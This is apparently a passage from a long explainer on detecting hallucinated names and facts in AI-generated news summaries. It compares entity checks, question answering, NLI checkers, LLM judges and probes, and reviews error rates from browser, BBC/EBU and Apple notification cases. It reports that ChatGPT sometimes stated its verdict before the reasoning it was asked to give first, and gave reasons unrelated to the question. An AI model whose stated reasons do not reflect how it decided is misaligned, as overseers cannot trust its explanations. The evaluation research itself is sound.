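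In the preprint of the same title (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021), the average posterior was 0.763 for supported names, 0.599 for factual hallucinations and 0.133 for false ones.

To get labelled examples, two of the researchers and three graduate students checked 2,838 entities in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. They used Wikipedia and Google to check anything the article didn't support:

| Label | Entities | Share |
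|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but factual | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported and false | 421 | 14.8% |
| From the article but misused | 55 | 1.9% |

Of the 862 entities that added information from outside the article, 51% were factual. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the annotators labelled an entity false if they could find nothing about it online. The share may be lower for other systems and datasets, because XSum's articles are missing their opening sentences, which trains a model to supply background.

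The published breakdown by type implies that about 73% of the unsupported countries and cities were correct, as were 71% of the organisations and 63% of the people, but only about 23% of the dates and of the plain numbers. An editor with little time should therefore check unsupported dates and numbers first.

The researchers left out the 55 misused entities and tested EntFA on two yes-or-no questions: whether a name was a hallucination, and whether it was factual. F1 here is the average over the two answers, and all figures are percentages:

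| | Hallucination: accuracy | Hallucination: F1 | Factual: accuracy | Factual: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name search | 92.9 | 91.7 | 81.3 | 74.2 |
| Name search with synonyms | 90.8 | 89.4 | 81.3 | 74.8 |
| Word alignment | 78.4 | 71.1 | 81.7 | 66.0 |
| Fixed rule: not in article, prior above posterior | 74.2 | 55.0 | 84.5 | 57.8 |
| Trained hallucination labeller | 86.7 | 81.7 | 85.8 | 75.1 |
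| EntFA | 92.9 | 91.7 | 91.0 | 81.8 |

EntFA was no better than a name search at finding unsupported names. It was better at judging which names were factual, whereas a name search has to treat every unmatched name as false. But about 85% of the entities in the labelled data were factual, so a program that called everything factual would be more accurate than four of the five alternatives. EntFA's 91% accuracy improves on that, but the improvement is smaller than it looks in the table.

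Results for the three groups are less reassuring. EntFA found 85% of the factual hallucinations and 56% of the false names, but only 61% of the names it labelled as factual hallucinations were labelled correctly. By these figures, it labelled at least a third of the false names as unsupported but factual, so an editor who trusted that label would leave those errors in.

Although the method is designed around comparing the prior with the posterior, the comparison contributes little. Removing the prior lowered the F1 for factuality from 81.8% to 80.1%, while removing the posterior lowered it to 70.3%. The method therefore relies mostly on the posterior, and much of the posterior's knowledge seems to come from XSum. When the researchers trained the second model on CNN/DailyMail instead, many factual hallucinations got a very low posterior. EntFA would probably need retraining for a newsroom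 that covers different people and places.

There is some evidence that EntFA's judgements carry over to new summaries. In a larger set, it rated as factual 7,358 entities that were not in the article. Half of these appeared in the journalist's own summary, compared with 13% of the entities it rated false. On Maynez and colleagues' annotations, which needed a rough conversion to entity labels, its accuracy fell to 78.5% and its F1 to 60.2%, still the highest of the six methods. Its scores for whole summaries correlated only weakly with human ratings of factuality, at 0.18 and 0.27 on two datasets.

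### Looking for the name in a knowledge base

A probability doesn't show an editor which facts support a name. Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, looked for the missing facts in Wikidata, a public database that stores relations between entities. They linked each name in an XSum article to its Wikidata entry, collected the facts recorded there, and checked whether those facts led to the names in the reference summary.

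Dong and colleagues found that 59.9% of the locations in the reference summaries were not in the article. This is far more than the fifth of names that Nan and colleagues failed to match, probably because Dong and colleagues matched database entries instead of single words. Of the missing locations, 31.6% were one fact away from something in the article. Following chains of two facts barely raised that share, but increased the average number of facts per article from 790 to 5,365.

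One article reported a fire at a firm called Plasgran in Wimblington, which a summarisation model wrongly placed in Oxfordshire. Wikidata links Wimblington to Cambridgeshire, and a second model with access to such facts corrected the county. An editor could verify this link in seconds.

The correction worked less well for other types of name. The researchers measured how often names absent from the article matched the reference summary:

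| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68.7% | 73.4% |
| People | 80.0% | 76.1% |
| Organisations | 66.8% | 50.1% |

Some replacements may have been correct without matching the reference. Human annotators preferred the new name in 26.7% of judgements and the old one in 22.3%, and found neither factual in 31.3%.

A database link between two entities is better evidence than a model's memory, but it doesn't prove that the summary's sentence is true. Wikidata may link a politician to a city because she was born there, when the summary calls her its mayor. A missing link proves even less, because many people and places in the news have no entry.

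### Language-model judges on mixed summaries

*Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (2025) tested whether language-model judges can separate factual from non-factual hallucinations in 1,336 summaries. It reports accuracy separately for summaries with each kind and with none. The judges did particularly badly on factual hallucinations, often accepting true additions that the article did not support because they matched the model's prior knowledge. McKenna and colleagues found the same bias in simpler sentences. EntFA also scored poorly in this study, another reason to doubt that its results on XSum carry over.

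The judge could check such names against outside evidence, but that evidence is often missing. Only 35.9% of the entities in FHSumBench, the study's main test set, matched a Wikidata entry, and 55.2% matched one in a Wikipedia database. The study therefore used GPT-4o to write a short encyclopedia-style description of every entity. This fills the gaps, but the descriptions come from another model's memory rather than a source an editor can check. Some also lacked the context needed to distinguish entities with the same name.

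### Correct, but on what date?

The title in "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" was correct in 2015 but wrong in 2020, after his term had ended. EntFA's second model learned from BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. If a 2020 article mentions only "Mr Juncker" and the summary adds his old title, the model might still give that title a high probability and rate it as factual. A language-model judge with outdated knowledge could make the same mistake, or reject a new office-holder's correct title.

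The opposite problem occurs with older articles. Dong and colleagues point out that Wikidata listed Joe Biden as US president when they did their research, but the articles in their datasets predated his presidency. The 2025 study of judges gives a similar example, in which a description calls Donald Trump president for a text from 2016, before he took office. Such mismatches may also help explain why the Wikidata corrections worked best for locations, since facts such as which county a village is in rarely change.

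A checker that uses outside knowledge therefore needs the article's publication date and evidence of who held the office on that day. Checking against the article alone avoids this problem, as long as the model doesn't use its own knowledge. Such a checker flags "European Commission President" whether the article is from 2015 or 2020, and the editor has to look up the date in either case.

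## How does the approach compare with other factuality checks?

Checking names with an NLI model requires choosing which part of the summary to test and which model to use to test whether the article supports it. Other methods differ in one or both choices. Question-answering methods also focus on names, but they compare answers instead of scoring entailment. Trained checkers and language-model judges perform much the same test as an NLI model, but usually on a whole sentence or summary. A newer kind of detector examines the internal state of the model writing the summary and doesn't use the article.

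### Question answering

If a summary is faithful, a question about it should get the same answer from the article. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, turned this idea into a method called QAGS:

1. Use spaCy to find named entities and noun phrases in the summary, and take ten of them as answers.
2. For each answer, have a language model write ten questions that it would answer. The researchers used BART, which they trained on questions about CNN articles.
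3. Discard duplicates, very short questions and questions that a second model can't answer, and keep the 20 most probable.
4. Have the second model (BERT) answer each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article.
5. Score each pair of answers by the words they share, using F1, and average the scores.

The example is a report on Leeds's rugby league win over Castleford. In the article, Joel Moon scored his first try of the season, and Ryan Hall went to the sin-bin (a temporary suspension) for the first time in his career. In the summary, Kevin Sinfield scored the try and Hall "was sent to Leeds Rhino".

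| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the article | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who scored their first try of the season? | Kevin Sinfield | Joel Moon | 0 |
| Who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time? | Ryan Hall | No answer | 0 |
| How many matches did they win? | Six matches | Six matches | 1 |

With only these three questions, the summary would score 1/3. The question about the try reveals a wrong name and gives the editor the right one, which an entailment score doesn't provide. Asking questions would work just as well on the summary that names Tom Brandt as the councillor who proposed closing the library, because the article's answer to "Who proposed closing the library?" is Ruth Adeyemi.

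The question about Hall is less helpful because it produces a mismatch on his name, which is correct, rather than on the error, "Leeds Rhino". Asking where Hall was sent would have identified the wrong words.

Comparing answers by shared words has the same problem as name matching, because it can give two different people the same score as two names for one person. "Nigel Goldsmith" and "Zac Goldsmith" share one of their two words and get an F1 of 0.5. "Ruth Adeyemi" and "Councillor Adeyemi" also get 0.5, although they are the same person. Requiring an exact match doesn't solve this, and it lowered the correlation between QAGS and human ratings on CNN/DailyMail from 0.545 to 0.460.

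That correlation of 0.545, from 235 summaries, was nearly twice that of the next best measure, which counts words shared with the reference summary (0.297). On 239 XSum summaries, QAGS reached only 0.175, even though the researchers had restored each article's missing opening sentence. With five questions instead of 20, the CNN/DailyMail correlation fell to 0.416, perhaps because some errors never came up in a question.

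NLI models soon overtook QAGS on the sentence pairs from Falke and colleagues. QAGS ranked the correct sentence first in 72.1% of the pairs, compared with 67.6% for ESIM, the best NLI model in the 2019 experiment. The sentence-level ELECTRA model that Goyal and Durrett tested later in 2020 reached 82.0%.

Other methods use variations of these steps. FEQA also generates its questions from the summary. QuestEval generates a second set from the article and tries to answer them from the summary, so it can detect omissions. QAFactEval, a later method, keeps the overall design of QAGS but uses stronger components.

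### The older methods on the same summaries

Laban and colleagues ran two of the question-answering methods on their six test sets, alongside SummaC and other checks. They measured speed separately, on 503 CNN/DailyMail articles with a single graphics card:

| | Balanced accuracy | On the XSum set | Documents a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | 56.8% | 63.3% | 55,900 |
| FEQA | 58.7% | 56.0% | 34 |
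| NLI model on whole texts | 61.3% | 57.5% | 6,200 |
| FactCC | 62.8% | 57.6% | 13,900 |
| Arc entailment | 64.2% | 50.8% | 755 |
| QuestEval | 69.4% | 62.1% | 23 |
| SummaC-ZS | 72.1% | 58.4% | 435 |
| SummaC-Conv | 74.4% | 66.4% | 433 |

QuestEval was the best method that did not use NLI, and the gap between it and SummaC varied by test set. On Polytope, QuestEval scored 70.3% and SummaC-Conv 62.7%, a statistically significant difference. Polytope's annotators also marked omissions, which may have favoured a method based on questions about the article. On the test set from Pagnoni and colleagues, the difference between the two was not significant.

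SummaC-Conv processed documents about 19 times as fast as QuestEval. This speed is useful for checking an archive or scoring millions of outputs while training a summarisation model, but it is much less important for a newsroom that publishes a few hundred summaries a day, since QuestEval takes less than three seconds for each.

### ExHalder, a checker for headlines

Trained checkers learn from examples that resemble the task more closely than ordinary NLI pairs do. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Why is this misleading?*, built one at Google for machine-written news headlines. Their system, ExHalder, has two classifiers, both based on an 11-billion-parameter version of the language model T5:

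1. The first classifier reads the headline and the article, and writes "Entail" or "Contradict" followed by a short explanation.
2. The second reads the same text plus the explanation, and gives its own verdict.
3. The system averages the two probabilities.

Both classifiers first learned from NLI datasets in which people had explained their labels. A third model learned to write further explanations, which the researchers added to the training data. Finally, they trained the system on 5,190 headlines that people with journalism degrees had labelled as supported or not. These are the results on 731 other headlines:

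| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on the headlines alone | 82.4% | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| ExHalder without the NLI data | 82.1% | 76.0% | 66.1% |
| ExHalder without explanations | 83.2% | 80.0% | 64.7% |
| ExHalder | 84.5% | 82.6% | 67.2% |

The NLI data mainly reduced false alarms. Precision rose by more than six points, but recall barely changed, and ExHalder still missed a third of the hallucinated headlines. The figures imply that it flagged about 7% of the sound headlines, which would give a balanced accuracy of roughly 80%.

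ExHalder's explanations can save an editor time even when the verdict is wrong. One headline gave wrestling results for a date in 2019, but the article was from March 2021, and ExHalder's explanation was "conflicting dates - 2021 vs 2019". ExHalder also flagged a correct headline about a lockdown "till March 31" because it did not connect the date with the article's phrase "March end". An editor could quickly dismiss that flag. But the first classifier writes its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation may not be the real reason for the verdict.

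Shen and colleagues also tested ExHalder on summaries, without the headline training. Its accuracy averaged 81.0% over four datasets, compared with 76.3% for Q2, a question-answering method, and 74.6% for a T5 model of the same size trained only on Adversarial NLI. Plain accuracy can overstate how good a checker is if it passes too many summaries. On SummEval, where about 82% of the summaries have the top rating for consistency, passing every summary would beat both Q2 (77.3%) and the Adversarial NLI model (72.9%), but not ExHalder (87.0%).

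### AlignScore and MiniCheck

AlignScore and MiniCheck are closely related to NLI models, but their training is better suited to long documents. AlignScore's training data contains 4.7 million examples from 15 datasets. It scores summaries as SummaC does, but uses larger pieces of the article.

MiniCheck estimates the probability that a document supports a single claim, which can be a summary sentence or something shorter. Its developers trained it on synthetic examples and, according to *GauntletScore* (2026), showed that a small model could match GPT-4 on this task.

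Katwe and colleagues compared MiniCheck, AlignScore, SummaC and ROUGE-L in September 2026, using the 1,600 SummEval summaries. MiniCheck's scores had a correlation of 0.380 with human consistency ratings, compared with 0.140 for AlignScore, 0.139 for ROUGE-L and 0.134 for SummaC. On these figures, AlignScore and SummaC, two well-known entailment checkers, would be no better than ROUGE-L, which counts shared words.

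There are reasons to doubt the size of that gap. Katwe and colleagues write that they did not recompute MiniCheck, but their results include scores for it. They also describe SummaC as one minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over the summary's sentences, whereas the published method uses the probability of entailment. The two versions can give very different scores to a sentence with an invented name, because such a sentence is usually neutral, with low probabilities of both entailment and contradiction. If "Helen Forsyth voted against the closure" had probabilities of 0.03 for entailment and 0.07 for contradiction, the published method would score it 0.03 and their version would score it 0.93.

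The HaluMap experiments are probably a fairer guide, and they put MiniCheck about seven points ahead of SummaC-ZS on the mixed collection LLM-AggreFact.

MiniCheck can also replace the general NLI model inside an entity check. After software splits the summary into claims with one name each, MiniCheck can test each claim against the article.

### Language-model judges, from ChatGPT to GPT-4

A language model can judge factual consistency from a prompt alone. In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*, Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) gave ChatGPT the article and the summary and asked for a yes or no on whether they were consistent. The prompt defined consistency as "all information in the summary is supported by the article". In a second version, they asked the model to reason step by step before answering. They counted answers such as "mostly consistent" as no.

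Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SIFiD*, repeated the test with GPT-4 Turbo. They changed the prompt for Polytope to ask about omissions as well. These are balanced accuracies on the SummaC test sets:

| | Average of six | XSum set |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 74.4% | 66.4% |
| ChatGPT, answer only | 69.5% | 64.7% |
| ChatGPT, with reasoning | 74.0% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, answer only | 78.8% | 61.0% |
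| GPT-4 Turbo, with reasoning | 78.1% | 66.4% |

ChatGPT with reasoning scored about the same as SummaC-Conv without training for the task, and GPT-4 Turbo scored four points higher. On XSum, however, GPT-4 Turbo's short answers were less accurate than a name lookup, which scored 63.3%. This may be because XSum summaries often add true information that isn't in the article. The dataset labels these additions as errors, but model judges often accept them.

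Luo and colleagues found that ChatGPT missed many unfaithful summaries, though it passed more than 95% of the faithful ones in five of the six sets (XSum was apparently the exception). On the summaries from Falke and colleagues, its balanced accuracy with reasoning was 74.3%. If it passed at least 95% of the faithful summaries there, it caught at most about 54% of the unfaithful ones.

Many of ChatGPT's mistakes involved summaries that copied most of their words from the article. One article reported that half of the income of Radio Rentals, an Australian company, came from people on welfare payments. The summary left out "half of", and ChatGPT accepted it. When ChatGPT had to choose between that sentence and the correct one, it identified the missing words. On the full set of 373 such pairs, it chose correctly 85.2% of the time, slightly more often than people did (83.9%). However, a newsroom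 checking a summary would not have a correct version for ChatGPT to compare it with.

ChatGPT's stated reasons were not always reliable either. Even when the prompt asked for reasoning first, it sometimes gave its verdict at the start, so the reasoning could not have guided the verdict. When Luo and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 10, ChatGPT gave a 1 to an accurate summary that three experts had given full marks. Its stated reason was that the summary left out details, although the prompt asked only how well the article supported the summary.

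### Using NLI to prepare the article for a judge

Yang and colleagues also combined the two approaches. Their method, SIFiD, scores each article sentence against each summary sentence by subtracting the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment. It keeps article sentences that score above zero against at least one summary sentence, along with the sentences on either side. GPT-4 Turbo then receives this shortened article instead of the full one.

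The filter removed 61% of the sentences on average and raised average accuracy from 78.8% to 79.9%. But the whole gain came from Polytope and the summaries from Falke and colleagues, and accuracy on Polytope alone rose from 66.0% to 74.4%. Without Polytope, the average fell slightly, from 81.4% to 80.9%, so the filter looks more useful for saving money than for catching errors.

The filter could also remove the evidence that a name is wrong. A sentence that strongly contradicts the summary gets a low score, so the filter drops it unless a neighbouring sentence qualifies. In the library story, the filter might drop the sentence about Tom Brandt's vote when the summary says he voted for the closure. Keeping sentences with high contradiction scores too, as SENTLI does, would avoid this.

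### Judges and small checkers in 2025 and 2026

Newer models rarely appear in comparisons on the SummaC sets, so it is hard to measure them directly against ChatGPT and GPT-4 Turbo. The tests that do include them use different tasks.

In *Halluverse-M³* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o correctly classified 90.1% of entity errors in English dialogue summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 86.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.2%. GPT-4o's score fell to 79.0% for wrong relations, such as a wrong cause or time order. However, the models received the original summary along with the altered one and only had to name the type of error, which is much easier than finding a wrong name by reading the source. GPT-4o had also written the errors, which may have helped it recognise them.

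Stronger judges can also be too strict. In tests by Aarnes and Setty, GPT-5 rejected about a quarter of the true claims.

The main current comparison is the leaderboard for LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets of documents and claims that people have labelled as supported or not. A model's score is its average balanced accuracy across the datasets, weighted equally. *GauntletScore* lists the top five in November 2026 as Jev from Type-Safe, Clef from Cloudflare, Decider from Perplexity, d1-ultra from Liquid AI and Nimble from Bespoke Labs. Jev, at least, is a decision model, which returns a verdict that software can act on and a measure of confidence.

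A checker's rank on this leaderboard is only a loose guide to how well it works on news. The datasets include news summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, but also interviews, meetings and Wikipedia claims. The overall score weights all eleven datasets equally, so a checker that did 11 points worse on XSum would lose only one point overall. An editor choosing a checker should look at the scores on the two news datasets separately.

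*GauntletScore* also describes an experiment by Do Rosario and Atef (2026) with 495 claims from the collection. They ran a decision model on every claim and passed a claim to a large general model only when the decision model's confidence was low. The two models were statistically tied in accuracy but made different errors. Passing claims on changed the cost more than the accuracy, and the saving depended on how many claims were passed on, not on which confidence signal selected them.

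The most useful finding for a newsroom may be that the two models make different errors. It could run both models on every summary and have a person review the disagreements, which might catch mistakes that one model alone would miss. This would cost more than using one model, and the experiment did not test it.

Some small checkers now imitate the reasoning of larger models. *ThinknCheck* (2026) gives the prompt used to produce its training data. It asks a language model for a few short reasoning steps and then a single "YES" or "NO", "only using the facts in the document". It also includes the claim that the model has "access to a wealth of information", which seems unwise when the verdict should not depend on outside knowledge. A prompt for checking names would do better to omit that claim and ask for the name, the supporting sentence and then the verdict.

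### Probes that work without the article

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tried to detect invented names as a model writes them. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations for token i from a layer near the end of the model. The weights w and the constant b are learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability. A name's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

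To get training labels, the researchers had Llama and other models write long, detailed answers. Claude, with web search, then marked each name, date or citation as supported or not. On answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the best probe had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The probe adds almost no time because it uses numbers that the model computes anyway.

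The probe caught 72% of the invented entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the real ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. The labels are also imperfect. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia text, the labelling system found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

The larger problem for news summaries is that the labels are based on what is true, not on what the article supports. "Jean-Claude Juncker" should pass even if the article has only "Mr Juncker". A summary that swaps two councillors' roles could also pass, since both are real people, and the researchers list such errors as a weakness. Real but obscure people may fail, because the researchers treated a name as hallucinated when the web search found too little about it. This could be a serious drawback for local news.

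Probes can be trained to predict whether a text agrees with its source. Obeso and colleagues cite work from 2024 that did this for summaries, but their own probes are best suited to text written without a source.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors across 17 datasets. Some detectors use only a model's output, while others use its token probabilities or activations. Access to the model's internals raised the best achievable results but did not reliably improve detection, and the detectors' ranking changed with the task and the model. XSum was the only summarisation dataset, and each label covered a whole response, so the comparison doesn't show which detector finds wrong names in news summaries.

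### Do the measures agree with one another?

Scores from these checks often do not rise and fall together, as they would if all the checks measured faithfulness well. Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) found this in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, and Katwe and colleagues report that the average correlation between pairs of measures in that study was below 0.45. Some of the disagreement is reasonable, since a name lookup and a pronoun check detect different errors. But it also means that a summary's rating can depend heavily on which checker a newsroom chooses. Kulkarni and colleagues found that combining several measures worked better than using any one of them.

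Even a good checker can miss small differences between systems. In the comparison by Katwe and colleagues, MiniCheck gave seven of the 16 summarisation systems in SummEval a perfect average score. Most of these systems copy heavily from the article, so nearly every sentence has clear support. A score of 1.0 indicates that MiniCheck found no unsupported sentences, but the summaries may still differ in quality.

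A judge model's activations may also contain information about summary quality that its score leaves out. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate the SummEval summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They recorded each model's activations just before it gave its score, and trained probes to predict the expert ratings from a few dozen features of those activations. In seven of eight cases, the probes' predictions matched the expert ratings better than the models' scores did.

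The exception concerns faithfulness. These are the results for consistency, where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts and 0 is chance:

| | Judge's own score | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.639 | 0.557 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.532 | 0.694 |

Only one of the two judges lost useful information when it gave its score. The largest gap was for fluency, which has nothing to do with wrong names. The probes also had the advantage of learning from 1,280 expert-rated summaries, while the judges had none. Similar training improved the judges' scores but did not close the gap overall. Haldar and colleagues recommend using probes to diagnose a judge, not to replace its score, and a newsroom that uses a commercial model usually can't access the activations a probe needs.

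### Speed, cost and finding the wrong name

Editors need more than accuracy on whole summaries. The times in the first three rows below come from Laban and colleagues, and the rest come from Katwe and colleagues. The hardware differed, so only large gaps between the times are meaningful.

| | What it can point to | Time per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The unmatched name | About 0.001 seconds |
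| SummaC-ZS | The summary sentence and its closest match in the article | 0.14 seconds |
| QuestEval | A mismatched answer, often a name, and the article's answer | 2.6 seconds |
| AlignScore | The summary sentence and the best chunk of the article | 0.8 seconds |
| MiniCheck | The sentence or claim | 7.6 seconds |
| GPT-4 as a judge | Whatever the prompt asks for | 3.0 seconds |

The running time given for MiniCheck is for an ordinary processor, and a graphics card would shorten it. GPT-4 was the only method with a per-use fee, at $0.15 per document, or $75 for 500 summaries. Because GPT-4 is an old model, its price is a poor guide to what current models cost.

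SummaC's 0.14 seconds does not include the extra time needed to check each name. If a language model first splits the summary into claims, that step may take longer than all the entailment scoring combined, which would remove much of the speed advantage over a judge. Li and colleagues similarly found that their detectors often took longer to gather evidence than to score it.

A judge is the most flexible at pointing out errors, because it can be prompted to give each wrong name, the relevant sentence and a correction. But its explanation is also generated text and can be wrong. An NLI check gives the editor a sentence copied from the article, which the editor can read to decide whether the name is right.

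### When to choose an entity-based NLI check

An entity-based NLI check is a good choice for a newsroom that has many summaries, wants to keep unpublished articles on its own computers, and needs a separate result for each name. It also suits a strict rule against outside information, because it has less background knowledge to draw on than a large judge model, though it may still use some. The newsroom should have a few hundred labelled summaries of its own to set the threshold. Where possible, it should score the claims with MiniCheck or a similar trained checker rather than a model trained only on MNLI.

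The NLI check is a worse choice than an LLM judge when the newsroom has few summaries and can use a strong current model. A judge that reads the whole article is better able to work out who "she" is, combine facts from distant paragraphs and notice that a quotation belongs to someone else. Judges have scored higher than SummaC in tests, but most of that lead comes from GPT-4 Turbo, and small trained checkers have since caught up with general models on at least one set of claims. A trial on the newsroom's own articles is therefore more informative than a leaderboard ranking.

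Question answering is more useful than natural language inference when an editor wants the correct name as well as a flag on the wrong one. A name lookup is enough to find names that appear nowhere in the article. Checking whether a name is factually correct, not just supported by the article, requires outside evidence.

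## Can it be relied on to flag or choose summaries?

An entailment check produces a score. A newsroom could use low scores to warn an editor before publication, and a summarisation system could use the scores to choose between drafts or as a training signal. A checker may be good enough for one of these uses but not for another.

### When errors are rare, most warnings are false

Suppose a newsroom produces 1,000 summaries, 50 of which contain an error, and its checker is right about 74.4% of the faulty summaries and the same share of the sound ones. The error rate is an assumption, but 74.4% is SummaC-Conv's average balanced accuracy in the tests by Laban and colleagues.

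| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an error | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| Sound | 243 | 707 | 950 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

Only 37 of the 280 warnings are correct, or 13%. There are 19 times as many sound summaries as faulty ones, so the false alarms outnumber the real errors even though the checker is equally accurate on both. In general,

share of warnings that are correct = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

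where p is the share of summaries with an error, c is the share of those that the checker catches, and f is the share of sound summaries that it wrongly flags. With the same checker, 3% of warnings would be correct if 1% of summaries had errors, and 42% if 20% did. At the assumed 5%, a checker would have to be right 95% of the time on both kinds before half its warnings were correct. SummaC-Conv's best score on any of the six test sets was 89.5%.

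The check can still save time. An editor who read 280 summaries at random would expect to find 14 errors, while one who read the 280 flagged summaries would find 37. The main risk is that an editor who keeps finding no errors in flagged summaries stops taking the warnings seriously. Summaries that pass are also less likely to contain an error (1.8%, compared with 5% of all summaries), but 13 errors still get through.

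Checking each name separately makes false alarms more likely. If a summary has ten correct names and the checker wrongly flags 5% of correct names, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This assumes the mistakes are independent, which they probably aren't when several names appear in the same difficult sentence.

### How often are current news summaries wrong?

The best recent evidence on the error rate comes from a study of web browsers that summarise the page a reader has open. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested Google Chrome with Gemini, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, and Perplexity Comet. They collected political articles published by 15 US outlets between January 2024 and June 2025, and had each browser summarise them in February and March 2026. The final set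 has 13,777 articles and 41,331 summaries.

GPT-5.5 split each summary into self-contained sentences, checked each one against the article, and labelled it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. These labels are much the same as the three used in NLI. On average, 82.8% of a summary's sentences were supported, 2.5% were contradicted and 14.7% were unverifiable.

| | Supported | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
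|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |

Edge had the most accurate sentences, but Comet had more summaries with no unsupported sentences. This may be because Comet's summaries are shorter, so each has fewer sentences that could be wrong.

GPT-5.5's labels look fairly reliable. They matched human labels on 94% of 880 sentences from 90 summaries. Labeling every sentence supported would have matched about 81%, since people judged 163 of them unsupported. Two annotators working separately agreed on 87% of 269 sentences, so some of GPT-5.5's disagreements with the human labels are probably on sentences that people also find unclear.

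One annotator sorted the 163 unsupported sentences by cause and found that only nine contained a made-up claim. Each of the nine was in a different summary, so 10% of the 90 summaries had one. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

The number of "wrong" summaries therefore depends heavily on what an editor counts as an error, and so does the value of a warning. Here is the formula again with the same 74.4% checker:

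| What counts as an error | Summaries with one | Warnings that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up claim | 10% | 24% |
| Any sentence without full support | 73.5% | 89% |

Many of the warnings behind the 89% would be about loose wording or harmless background, so the figure is less of an improvement than it looks. For example, one summary described Sensex and Nifty as Indian stock indices, which is true but not in the article. The table only illustrates the effect of the definition, since one checker is unlikely to be equally accurate under both definitions.

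The most common problem was attribution, which accounted for 51 of the 163 sentences. Summaries often merged "A said X" and "B said Y" into a claim that both people said both things. In one case, a single rights advocate had predicted that around 200 immigration agents would carry out pre-dawn sweeps in Chicago, but the summary credited the details to rights advocates and local officials. Looking names up in the article would not reveal these errors. Xia and colleagues did not count wrong names separately or test an NLI checker on the summaries.

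Another 19 sentences used text from elsewhere on the page. One summary placed a fire in Redwood City, which appeared in the title of an embedded video but not in the article. A newsroom can avoid such false alarms by giving the checker everything the summariser received, including headlines and captions.

These results cover English-language political news in the US. The error rate may be different for local news, which has less familiar people and places. The companies behind the browsers can also change their models at any time.

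### Why the BBC's figures are higher

Studies of AI assistants by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, found much worse results. In the BBC's first study, from February 2025, journalists found significant issues in 51% of answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reports that 19% of the answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers and dates, and that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles had been altered or did not exist in the article.

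A larger round followed in October 2025. For EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 core questions. Journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the 2,709 answers they evaluated. Sourcing was the most common problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%). Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, while the other three ranged from 30% to 37%. In the BBC's evaluations alone, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second.

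Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited these figures in July 2026.

The 45% comes from answers to questions about the news, so it does not estimate how often summaries of a given article are wrong. The broadcasters asked questions such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and the assistant had to find sources, judge whether they were up to date and decide which to trust. An answer could fail because it had no link or used an old death toll, neither of which is a problem when the system receives the article it has to summarise.

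An entailment check could help with part of the problem, because the sourcing evaluation measured whether the cited source supported the answer's claims. But the check doesn't test whether the source itself is reliable. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented remarks from a satirical radio segment as fact. Some of that answer might well have passed a check against a transcript of the segment.

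### Apple's news notifications

Apple's summaries of news notifications are closer to ordinary summarisation, because the phone condenses text that a news app has sent. One alert under the BBC's name contained the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two other false alerts with the BBC logo. One was that Luke Littler had won the world darts final, which he had not yet played, and the other was that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

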